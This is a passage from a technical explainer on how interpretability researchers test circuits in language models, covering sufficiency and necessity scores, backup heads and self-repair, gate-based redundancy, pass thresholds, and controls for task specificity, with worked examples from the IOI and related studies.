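However, their importance may have little to do with animacy itself. One of the highest-scoring connections runs from the input to the first MLP block. The clean and corrupted prompts differ only in the verb, for example "examined" and "blinded", so corrupting this connection gives the block the wrong verb, which affects everything that depends on the block. This connection would probably be necessary for almost any task in which the answer depends on the verb.

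The researchers also looked for a backup circuit by removing the sufficient circuit and repeating the search on what was left. The best circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.0004, or 0.056 when they removed only the top 20 edges. The repeated search makes it less likely that a working backup existed but was masked by other components counteracting it. Otherwise it adds little to the ablation result, because the whole remaining graph had already scored about the same.

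### Matching the right answer or matching the model

*S* compares a circuit with the full model. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* instead sets a fixed target. The researchers trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which should make circuits smaller and easier to read.

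The researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest set of nodes that achieved an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The nodes were much smaller than heads. Each was a single neuron, a single channel within a head, or a single place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. The researchers held all other nodes at their average value over the training text.

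One circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP block detect an opening quotation mark and classify its type, and an attention head later copies the type to the end of the string. Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall performance.

In the test of necessity, ablating each circuit while the rest of the model kept running severely impaired performance on the task. Ablating larger circuits impaired it only slightly more, which suggests that the smallest circuits already contained most of what the model needed for the task.

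The sufficiency result is harder to interpret, because a circuit can reach a loss of 0.15 without behaving like the model. Before the final measurement, the researchers adjusted the circuit's logits with a fitted scale and shift, and they say it is unclear whether this is principled. Suppose that on every prompt the full model has a logit difference of 4 and the circuit has one of 0.5. If *F*(0) is zero, *S* is 12.5%. With only two possible answers, the circuit's loss is 0.47, well above the target. But multiplying its logits by 4 raises the difference to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets the target. The loss after rescaling therefore shows that the circuit has the right information, but not that its preference for the right answer is as strong as the model's.

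*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) describes a replication on simple English tasks in which pruning found a small circuit even for a nonsensical task. In the original task, the model had to continue a sentence with "he" or "she" to match a name, and a circuit of about 10 nodes did this well. The researcher then changed the right answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning the same model still produced a circuit of only about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, or more than 95% accuracy. A comparison with the full model would have exposed the problem, since the full model has no reason to give those answers.

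Another test used sentences with two names in which the right pronoun matched the first name. In the prompts used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The researcher repeated the search 100 times, and 77 of the circuits reached a loss below 0.15. On new prompts with two people of the same gender, the model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it close to zero. These circuits had passed the sufficiency test by using a rule that the model does not follow.

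Part of the explanation is a normalisation step just before the logits, which rescales the final activations to a standard size. A pruned circuit writes less to the residual stream, so this step amplifies what remains and can turn a weak signal into a confident answer. When the researcher held the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. This change improved the results on same-gender prompts in one model but made them worse in another, so it is not a complete solution.

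The replication does not show that OpenAI's circuits are wrong, because it used different tasks and replaced deleted nodes with zeros. Zeros gave smaller circuits than averages did, but the researcher suspects in hindsight that averages would have been more faithful. OpenAI's necessity test also gives some evidence that pruning did not effectively invent the circuits, since removing an invented circuit would be less likely to cripple the model. But the test doesn't prove that a circuit works the same way in the full model as in the pruned one. In the replication, some nodes represented different things in the two models.

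### Pass marks

Researchers must choose a cut-off for stopping a search, such as the 85% in the animacy study or OpenAI's loss of 0.15. Chang and Bergen chose the smallest subnetwork whose correlation with the word-pair predictions was within 0.04 of the correlation they got without any pressure to keep the subnetwork small. These cut-offs are practical choices, and neither formula implies a particular one.

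The choice of threshold can determine whether a circuit passes. The IOI circuit, at 87%, would pass a threshold of 70% or 85% but fail one of 90%. Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup heads, the Negative Name Mover Heads and a few others. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, an error of about 3%, so it would pass all three thresholds. Although only the simpler circuit would pass at 90%, they considered it the worse account of the model, because it departed much further from the model's behavior when they removed random sets of heads, or whole classes of heads, from both the circuit and the model.

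A fixed threshold is also useful only if scores mean the same thing across studies. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the hand-found IOI circuit would pass a 90% threshold with mean values but fail a 70% threshold with resampled ones. Changing the baseline or the performance measure can also move a score across the threshold.

A circuit doesn't necessarily become more accurate as its score approaches 100%. In Gao and Gao's study, *S* rose from between 50% and 60% with 79 heads to about 230% with 189. Adding the extra heads one at a time would probably produce a circuit that scored close to 100%. That circuit would meet any threshold, but only because the effects of helpful and harmful heads happened to balance.

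Reporting the score at many sizes avoids some of these problems. The animacy researchers measured faithfulness for circuits of 30 edges and up, so readers can see what a stricter or looser cut-off would have selected. OpenAI's researchers varied the target loss and found the smallest circuit at each value. They found that sparse models have circuits about 16 times smaller across the range they tested, so the result does not depend on choosing a target of 0.15.

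## Why a circuit can pass one test and fail the other

Take a model with only two components, A and B. Each outputs 1 when it works normally and 0 when a researcher ablates it. The proposed circuit is A alone, so B is the complement. Whether A passes the two tests depends on how the model combines the outputs:

| Model | Output | Full model | A alone | B alone | *S* | *N* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
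| OR | max(A, B) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| AND | A × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| ADDER | ½A + ½B | 1 | ½ | ½ | 50% | 50% |

With OR, A and B can each produce the full output alone, so removing A changes nothing. With AND, removing A destroys the output, but A cannot produce it without B. With ADDER, each component supplies half the output, so the two scores agree.

Chang and Bergen describe how a circuit in a language model can pass one test and fail the other. The circuit is sufficient but not necessary if it duplicates work done elsewhere in the model, and necessary but not sufficient if it performs only one step of the task and no other part performs that step.

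### The gap between the scores

Subtracting the formula for *N* from the formula for *S* gives

$$S-N=\frac{F(C)+F(M\setminus C)-F(M)-F(0)}{F(M)-F(0)}$$

If every score is measured from *F*(0), the numerator is the circuit's score alone plus the complement's score alone, minus their joint score. It is zero when the two separate scores add up to the joint score, positive when the circuit and the complement can do some of the same work, and negative when they depend on each other.

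Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.1 for the fully ablated model, 3.1 for the circuit alone and 2.4 for the model without the circuit. Then sufficiency *S* is 88% and necessity *N* is 32%. Without the circuit, the model still recovers 68% of the behaviour, so it has a second route that the circuit leaves out.

Removing the top 20 edges in the animacy study eliminated the behaviour, but reproducing it took far more edges, so those 20 edges have a negative gap.

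In general, *N* equals 100% minus the complement's sufficiency score. The gap therefore stays the same if the circuit and its complement are swapped. It measures how the model's computation is split between them, and doesn't show which one better explains the behaviour.

Suppression by a component outside the circuit can also produce a large positive gap between *S* and *N*, even if the model has no second route. Suppose A adds 1 to the score and the outside component responds by subtracting 0.7, so the full model scores 0.3. Ablating the outside component raises the score to 1, so *S* is 333%. If A is ablated instead, the outside component has nothing to suppress, so the score is 0 and *N* is 100%. Redundancy lowers *N*, while suppression raises *S* above 100%, so a reader needs both scores, not only their difference, to tell the two causes apart.

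A gap of zero can also hide a more complicated structure. If half of a model's output comes from an OR gate and half from an AND gate, and the circuit contains one input of each, both scores are 50%. The OR gate's redundancy and the AND gate's dependence on both inputs cancel, so the result looks the same as an ADDER's.

The results also depend on how performance is measured. In an ADDER with a logit difference of 4, each of the two components contributes 2. If performance is measured by accuracy, either component alone is enough to choose the right name every time, so *S* is 100% and *N* is 0%, which makes the ADDER look like an OR gate.

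### Which gates a search can find

Real circuits combine many such gates. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* treats each node that receives several inputs as an AND, OR or ADDER gate and works out which inputs a search can detect.

Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate, because corrupting either one stops the output. It misses the inputs of an OR gate, because when one is corrupted, the other is still clean and is enough to produce the output. Denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate, because restoring either one brings the output back, but it misses the inputs of an AND gate, because restoring one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. Both methods find the inputs of an ADDER.

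The researchers checked this on a one-layer transformer with two heads, each of which outputs 1. The node that reads them receives their sum *x* and outputs min(*x*, 1), which makes it an OR gate. A search such as ACDC, which deletes one edge at a time, proceeds as follows:

1. With both edges intact, *x* is 2 and the output is 1.
2. The search cuts the edge from head A. Now *x* is 1 and the output is still 1, so it deletes the edge for good.
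3. The search cuts the edge from head B. Now *x* is 0 and the output falls to 0, so it restores this edge.

The resulting circuit contains only B, or only A if the search tested B first. Testing A again at the end would not help, because A's contribution is visible only when B is missing, and B is still present.

Learned masks also keep a single branch, because adding the second edge makes the circuit larger without bringing its output closer to the model's. EAP finds neither branch, because both gradients are zero at *x* = 2. The study did not test EAP-IG, which averages gradients and so should give each edge half of the credit on this gate. However, the circuits EAP-IG found in Zheng and colleagues' comparison were not necessary.

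The same analysis shows that the smallest sufficient circuit and the smallest necessary circuit are usually different:

| Gate | Inputs needed for sufficiency | Inputs needed for necessity |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all | any one |
| OR | any one | all |
| ADDER | all | all |

A search for the smallest sufficient circuit therefore has a reason to leave out redundant branches even when it works perfectly.

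#### Combining noising and denoising

To fix this, the researchers ran both kinds of intervention. For ACDC, they added the changes in KL divergence from noising and denoising, and compared the total with the threshold. For EAP, they added the scores from the clean and corrupted runs. For Edge Pruning, they trained two masks separately and averaged them, because optimising both objectives together can make their gradients interfere.

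The paper tests the combined method in GPT-2 small on IOI, the greater-than task and a grammar task (choosing "themselves" after "Many girls insulted"). Across circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a circuit found by the combined method did more damage than removing one of the same size found by noising alone. The paper calls this better completeness, but removing a circuit tests its necessity. The difference was largest for EAP, as the analysis predicts. Faithfulness also improved for EAP, but was otherwise about the same as with noising alone. Denoising alone gave less faithful circuits.

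The combined method also produced more consistent circuits across repeated searches than noising did. For Edge Pruning's IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, two runs differed on about 90 fewer edges on average.

By comparing the two searches, the researchers also labeled each edge as part of an AND gate if only noising found it, an OR gate if only denoising found it, or an ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two edges into the same node. For AND gates, removing two did about as much harm as removing one, while for ADDERs it did clearly more. For OR gates, removing one did very little harm.

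In the IOI circuit, AND gates mostly took their inputs from heads with different roles, while OR gates mostly took theirs from heads with the same role. For example, several Induction Heads feed one S-Inhibition Head, and any one of them may be enough. This pattern fits the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned by hand.

The labels are less reliable for real components than for the toy gates, because real components have graded effects. If the noising circuit is larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND edges. The researchers made the two circuits equal in size, which kept such errors low in their tests but cannot rule them out. They also acknowledge that the similar faithfulness scores make it hard to show that the combined circuits are better in practice.

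### The backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found redundancy while checking whether they had identified every Name Mover Head, since each class of heads in their circuit had several members. When they knocked out all three known Name Mover Heads together, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

By this measure, the three heads that write "Mary" most strongly have an *N* of about 5%, although path patching had shown that each has a large effect on the logits. The results differ because later heads could change their output in response to the knock-out, which path patching prevents.

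With the Name Mover Heads missing, heads that had helped only slightly, including the eight Backup Name Mover Heads, became the main contributors. The Negative Name Mover Heads also pushed the model away from the right name less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to favour it.

*Copy Suppression* measured how much each group contributed to the recovery by comparing the direct effect of every head after the Name Mover Heads on the logit difference before and after the ablation. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase, because they have less to suppress when the Name Mover Heads are gone. That share of the recovery came from weaker opposition to the right answer rather than from other heads taking over the copying.

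#### The completeness test

Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to catch omissions of this kind. For every set *K* of components in the circuit, the circuit and the full model should behave alike after *K* is removed from both:

$$\left|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\right|\approx 0\qquad\text{for every }K\subseteq C$$

In the OR model, the circuit {A} fails when *K* is {A}. Removing A leaves the circuit empty, so it scores 0, while the full model still has B and scores 1.

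Sufficiency and necessity are the two extreme cases of this test. If *K* is empty, the formula compares the circuit with the full model, which tests sufficiency. If *K* is the whole circuit, it compares the fully ablated model with the model without the circuit, which tests necessity. These last two models perform equally when *N* is 100%.

A circuit can pass at both extremes and still be incomplete. For example, if a model's output is A × max(B, D), the candidate circuit {A, B} scores 1 on its own, so *S* is 100%. Removing the circuit leaves only D, and the output is 0 without A, so *N* is also 100%. But if *K* is {B}, removing *K* lowers the circuit's score to 0, while the full model still scores 1 because D replaces B. Something similar can happen in the IOI circuit. Backup heads depend on the same S-Inhibition Heads as the Name Mover Heads, so removing the whole circuit could disable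 a backup that the circuit omits.

Several later papers test only the second extreme. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* removes the circuit and measures the damage, on the grounds that testing too few sets *K* gives unreliable results. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a study of subject–verb agreement, calls a circuit complete if ablating it does as much damage as ablating every component under consideration. In the example above, {A, B} would pass either test.

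The full test takes a lot of computation because a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tried three ways of choosing *K*: ten random sets, whole classes of heads, and a greedy search that added one head at a time to *K* to make the gap as large as possible. At each step, the search considered ten heads chosen at random from those still in the circuit.

The random sets and the classes gave only small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. The circuit's faithfulness was also 87%, but this is a coincidence. One set the search found contained two Name Mover Heads (9.6 and 9.9), two Induction Heads (5.5 and 5.8) and a Previous Token Head (2.2). The sets generally mixed classes, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

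So the 26 heads are not a complete account of the task by Wang and colleagues' definition. The result shows that the rest of the model can respond to damage in ways that cannot be predicted from the circuit, but it does not invalidate the roles that Wang and colleagues found for the heads.

#### The smaller circuit

The 13-head version of the circuit was more faithful than the 26-head version but did worse on the tests that remove random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. When the Name Mover Heads are removed, for instance, the 13-head version has no other heads to copy the name, while the full model has backup heads.

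This is weaker evidence for the larger circuit than it may seem, because the researchers chose the backup heads by knocking out the Name Mover Heads and looking for which heads took over. The larger circuit was therefore built to pass a test that removes the Name Mover Heads again. The greedy search was a more independent test, and both circuits did about equally badly on it.

### Self-repair in other models

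In self-repair, later components make up for an ablated one. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might have led GPT-2 small to develop backup heads that do this. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to rely on any one of them.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, also found self-repair in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla-family model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore does not require dropout, though dropout could still have encouraged it in GPT-2.

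The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays, and ablated one layer at a time. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the predicted token, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when they ablate the layer and let the later layers recompute.

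For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, since ablating a layer should also disrupt the layers that read from it. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 caused those in layer 20 to contribute more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

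Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They ablated heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of text, and defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly across tokens. Sometimes the repair was larger than the original effect, so ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

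#### Repair by rescaling

Part of this repair needs no backup component. It comes from the normalisation step before the logits, the same step that can make a pruned circuit look too confident. Ablating a head that agrees with the rest of the residual stream makes the stream smaller, so this step amplifies what remains. If *r* is the stream's old size divided by its new one, then for a head in the last layer

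$$\Delta\text{logit}=(r-1)\cdot\text{logit}+r\cdot\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the rescaling factor *r* is 1.02. Removing the head subtracts 0.51 from the logit, but the 2% rescaling adds 0.30, which offsets more than half of the loss and leaves a net drop of 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda tested this on a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The residual stream shrank on 91% of these tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They estimate very roughly that rescaling accounts for up to 30% of self-repair on average. Rescaling should matter less for a logit difference because it multiplies a smaller number. With a difference of 3.5, the same 2% change adds 0.07.

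#### Repair by removing opposition

Removing a head also has a smaller effect when later neurons normally cancel some of its output. If a head adds 1.0 and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by only 0.3. The Negative Name Mover Heads have the same effect in the IOI circuit.

A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved changed with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Adding a fixed list of neurons to the circuit therefore could not account for this kind of repair.

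Because of self-repair, *N* underestimates what a circuit does in the intact model. Rushing and Nanda think this is often tolerable when the aim is only to decide which heads belong in a circuit, because a few heads matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. The underestimate is a greater risk for borderline heads and for narrow tasks such as IOI, where repair can be almost complete.

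### Overdetermined causes

Philosophers have long studied a similar problem. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it, a simple test that removes one cause at a time would identify neither rock as a cause. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the common definition of overdetermination, in which two or more distinct sets of causes are each sufficient for the outcome.

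Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies this to neural networks and distinguishes it from preemption. In an example of preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have. Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption because the Name Mover Heads normally perform the task and the backups act only when those heads are missing.

Overdetermination and preemption can both give the same scores as the OR model, so *S* and *N* cannot distinguish them. In overdetermination, both components have direct effects in the intact model, whereas in preemption the second has little direct effect until a researcher removes the first.

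According to Mueller, ablation finds the active component in a case of preemption, where a backup would take over if that component failed, but misses the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect or the researcher keeps it from responding. Wang and colleagues found the Name Mover Heads with path patching, which keeps backups from responding. If they had knocked out all three heads in the ordinary way, the heads would have seemed to hardly matter.

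Testing every combination of components would solve the problem but would take far too long. Mueller recommends activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones. In an OR gate with both inputs off, switching on either input produces the output, so activation identifies both inputs. The combined noising and denoising search applies the same idea to whole circuits.

A circuit that researchers trace link by link can also include nodes that fail a test of necessity, because dependence at each link does not guarantee dependence across the whole chain. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder. Similarly, the output may depend on one node and that node on an earlier one, while ablating the earlier node leaves the output unchanged. Mueller argues for keeping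 some of these earlier nodes anyway, because they can explain how the model builds the information that later nodes use.

#### Newer evidence

In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Separate causes usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested every subset of small groups of neurons, using questions that required two steps, such as going from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and gave them the values they take on the first step alone, where the answer is "France". This often made the model prefer "France" to "Paris", while doing the same to 12 random neurons never did.

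A group of 12 has 4,096 subsets, few enough to measure them all. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer. Often two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it:

| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Of these, questions where two separate subsets each did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 | 7 |

Here the change of answer has more than one sufficient cause. If disturbing either of two groups makes the model stop answering "Paris", then that answer depends on both groups, so they act more like the inputs to an AND gate than like a group and its backup.

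This pattern can arise when neurons' effects simply add up. Suppose six neurons each lower the preference for "Paris" by 1 when patched. If the preference starts at 2, any three of them reverse it, so the six neurons contain two separate groups that can do so. If it starts at 4, reversing it takes five neurons, and any two groups of five overlap. Yavuz found separate subsets more often when the model's preference was weaker, in 13 of 15 questions with a logit difference below 4 but only 4 of 13 above it. The cut-off of 4 was chosen after looking at some of the data, so this is only suggestive. The neurons' effects were also close to additive. On average, patching a subset had about 80% of the effect predicted by adding its members' separate effects. The study therefore doesn't show redundancy that single ablations miss.

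In an OR gate, where two inputs are redundant, ablating either one does nothing and ablating both has a large effect, so the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects. The combined effect is smaller than the sum in an AND gate, or in a chain where the first ablation leaves little for the second to destroy. These patterns are easy to confuse. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studied Geneformer, a model of gene activity in cells. Ablating two features from the same biological pathway had 74% of the effect expected from adding their separate effects, and ablating three had 59%. The paper interprets this as redundancy, but a combined effect smaller than the sum points to an AND gate or a chain.

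### Is a backup part of the mechanism?

McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for an output if a later component would have produced it anyway. Researchers validating a circuit similarly have to decide whether a backup component belongs in the circuit or contributes only because of the ablation.

One reason to leave backups out of a circuit is that nobody ablates a model's heads in normal use. McGrath and colleagues remark that protecting against such damage seems to waste parameters. They speculate that training sometimes breaks a component, which would make backups useful during training even if they are useless afterwards.

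Rushing and Nanda first assumed that the models had learned self-repair, then found that part of it was a side effect of rescaling. Because ablations can put a model in unnatural states, they suspect that other examples of self-repair will have equally uninteresting explanations.

The backup heads in the IOI circuit are harder to dismiss, because Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text these heads sometimes copy names even when nothing is ablated. The backup heads also began copying names when given the residual stream that the Name Mover Heads normally read. This intervention is itself artificial, because it skips the layers in between, but it suggests that both groups of heads respond to the same signal.

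*Copy Suppression* provides evidence from the model's weights that the connection keeping the backup heads inactive is already present in the intact model. When a Name Mover Head copies a name, its output makes the backup heads attend less to that name, and the ablation only removes this input. How the connection works is still partly unclear. Removing the part of the Name Mover Heads' output that raises the score of "Mary" made little difference to most backup heads, even though that part is the obvious candidate for the signal.

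Rushing and Nanda suggest a general explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Many layers may refine a running guess at the next token, and several heads may be able to do the same job. The output of the first head to do it would also signal that the job is done, so later heads would not repeat it. To test this, they added some heads' outputs back into those heads' own inputs. Some heads then contributed less, as the hypothesis predicts, but others contributed more. Previous-token and induction heads do not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can explain only some heads.

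On this evidence, the IOI backup heads are a real part of GPT-2 small that is mostly inactive on IOI prompts. The same may not hold for every component that changes after an ablation. To separate the cases, a researcher can first repeat the knock-out with the final rescaling frozen at its normal value. Any repair that disappears was due to rescaling. The researcher can then explain the remaining repair by comparing each later component's direct effect before and after the knock-out. If the effect rises from near zero, the component may be a backup, and the researcher can check whether it ever does the same job in ordinary text. If the effect rises from a negative value towards zero, the component was suppressing the answer, and the knock-out removed the signal it was acting on.

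Whether to include the backup heads depends on the claim. An account of how GPT-2 small normally completes IOI sentences can leave out the eight backup heads, which contribute little there, but should keep the Negative Name Mover Heads, which are active. The resulting circuit has 18 heads, more than the 13-head version and fewer than the published one. A prediction of the effect of removing or editing the Name Mover Heads has to include the backups, because leaving them out would make the prediction wrong by most of the logit difference.

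## Controls: chance, statistics and other tasks

A circuit can score 90% on both sufficiency and necessity without being very specific to the task. If it is large, removing a random set of the same size might also break the model, and a random subgraph with most of the model's edges might reproduce the behaviour. A circuit may also score well because it contains components that every task depends on. Mechanistic Validity's *The Neuroscience Lens*, a guide that applies standards from brain research to circuits, compares such components to a factory's power line, since cutting the line stops production even though it is not part of any particular manufacturing process.

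Researchers cannot detect either problem from raw scores alone. They also need to know how removing other components affects the task and how removing the circuit affects other tasks.

### Matched random sets

Li and Subramani correct for size by ablating a random set of components in a separate run. They draw the set from outside the circuit and match both the number of components and the mix of types. A circuit of 15 heads and 5 MLP blocks would get a control of 15 other heads and 5 other blocks. They then define necessity as

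$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{control ablated}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{circuit ablated}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{intact}}}$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.90 when intact, 0.80 with the control set ablated and 0.20 with the circuit ablated. Necessity is (0.80 − 0.20) / 0.90, or 0.67. Comparing the ablated circuit with the intact model instead would give (0.90 − 0.20) / 0.90, or 0.78, but this includes some damage that removing any similar set would have done. If ablating the control set had lowered accuracy to 0.25, necessity would be only 0.06, and the circuit would matter little more than a random set.

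The measure is strict for large circuits. If ablating an equally large random set of components also destroys the model's performance, the score will be near zero even for a circuit that carries out the task. A low score then means only that the experiment cannot distinguish the circuit from a random set, not that the model can do without the circuit.

A matching set may also be impossible to find. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 MLP blocks, and when Li and Subramani searched for its addition circuit with EAP-IG, the top 10% of components included all 28. That leaves no MLP blocks for the control, and a control made of heads can't be used to measure how much of the damage comes from losing MLP blocks in general.

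### Comparing tasks

Beating a random control doesn't show that a circuit is specific to the task. Ablating a block that every task needs would do far more damage than ablating a random set, so the block would score well. Measuring performance on other tasks after the same ablation would detect such a block.

Neuropsychologists use a similar method to study brain injuries. If damage to one region impairs speech, that region might serve speech or might serve everything. The case is stronger if damage to region A impairs speech but not memory, while damage to region B impairs memory but not speech. This pattern is known as a double dissociation. Mechanistic Validity's guide recommends extending it to a table with one row for each circuit and one column for each task. Here is an invented example, showing the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

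| Circuit ablated | IOI | Greater-than | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 70 | 5 | 8 |
| Greater-than | 6 | 60 | 12 |
| Addition | 65 | 58 | 75 |

Removing either the IOI or the greater-than circuit harms that circuit's own task and leaves the other circuit's task almost intact. Removing the addition circuit harms all three tasks, so that circuit probably contains something they all need. Measuring only each circuit's effect on its own task would have given 70, 60 and 75, and the addition circuit would have looked best.

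Li and Subramani summarise such a table with a specificity gap. For task *A*, this is the damage from ablating *A*'s own circuit minus the average damage from ablating the circuits of the other tasks:

$$\text{gap}_A=\Delta_A^A-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{B\neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

Here Δ with subscript *A* and superscript *B* is the fall in accuracy on task *A* after ablating task *B*'s circuit, and *k* is the number of tasks. In the example, the gap for IOI is 70 − (6 + 65) / 2, or 34.5 points.

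The gap for addition is 75 − (8 + 12) / 2, or 65 points. It is the largest of the three, even though the addition circuit is the least selective, because the formula compares different circuits on one task and the other two circuits happen to do little harm to addition. Comparing the addition circuit's effects across tasks gives a gap of only 13.5 points. Both comparisons average 42.7 points over the three tasks, so an average gap is safe to interpret, but a claim about a particular circuit can only be judged from its whole row of the table.

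Mechanistic Validity's guide also proposes a reverse control, in which researchers train a model until it can no longer do the task, then check whether the supposed circuit has changed. If the Name Mover Heads still copied names after the model had lost the ability to do IOI, they would look more like something the model needs in general than part of how it does IOI. Researchers rarely run this test.

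### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani applied these controls to six tasks: adding two-digit numbers, evaluating Boolean expressions, IOI, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and answering two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. They used five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

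A task's circuit consisted of the nodes that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts. The researchers set those nodes to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts. They did this with both EAP-IG and RelP, for circuits of components (heads and MLP blocks) and circuits of neurons.

They also measured consistency across prompts as reuse, the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If one prompt's circuit has 20 nodes and 17 of them are in the task's circuit, reuse is 85%.

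| Search method | Nodes | Median reuse | Average necessity | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| RelP | heads and MLP blocks | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| EAP-IG | neurons | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| RelP | neurons | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component-level circuits are barely specific to their task. With EAP-IG, ablating the circuit for addition harms addition about as much as ablating the circuit for science questions does. With RelP, the gap between the harm from ablating a task's own circuit and the harm from ablating another task's circuit averages 5.4 points across five models. That average comes almost entirely from the two Gemma models, which each had a gap of more than 13 points, while the other three had gaps between −1.0 and 1.1. Neuron-level circuits are much more specific, despite their low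 reuse.

Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern, with average gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 points for neurons.

#### Why component-level circuits are not specific

Circuits for different tasks contain many of the same MLP blocks. To measure this overlap, Li and Subramani used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of nodes two circuits share by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 nodes that share 14 have an index of 14 / 26, or 0.54. EAP-IG's component-level circuits for different tasks had an average index of 0.56. The circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an index of only 0.23, so the choice of search method affected the result more than the choice of task.

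In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head sends 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt, a common pattern in heads that have nothing to copy. The other two attend to relevant words regardless of the task. Li and Subramani did not analyse what the MLP blocks do, but they suggest that the blocks do general work such as storing knowledge and putting tokens into a usable form.

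A circuit with many shared components could still have a specific part. To check, the researchers took pairs of tasks and ablated the components shared by both circuits separately from those found in only one. For this test, they kept only components that appeared in the circuits of all 1,000 prompts. Removing the shared part did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the exclusive part usually harmed other tasks about as much as its own, or more. But removing the part exclusive to the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. So this method can find a specific component-level circuit where one exists, which makes the negative results for the other tasks more convincing.

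These results also affect how to interpret earlier studies of overlap. Li and Subramani cite a study which found that 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's IOI circuit also belonged to the model's circuit for a task about coloured objects, and which took this as evidence of a shared method. Overlap between two related tasks cannot distinguish a shared method from components that every task uses, so an unrelated third task is needed as a control. The two tasks may still share a method, since both involve finding the relevant item and copying it.

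Li and Subramani raise the possibility that specificity is low because models may solve many tasks with the same general operations, not because the search failed. In that case, the shared components are worth studying in their own right. But it would still be wrong to call them the circuit for addition or for IOI, or to expect that changing them would affect only one task.

#### What consensus leaves out

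In an important exception to the neuron-level results, ablating the neurons that recurred across IOI prompts did not change accuracy on IOI.

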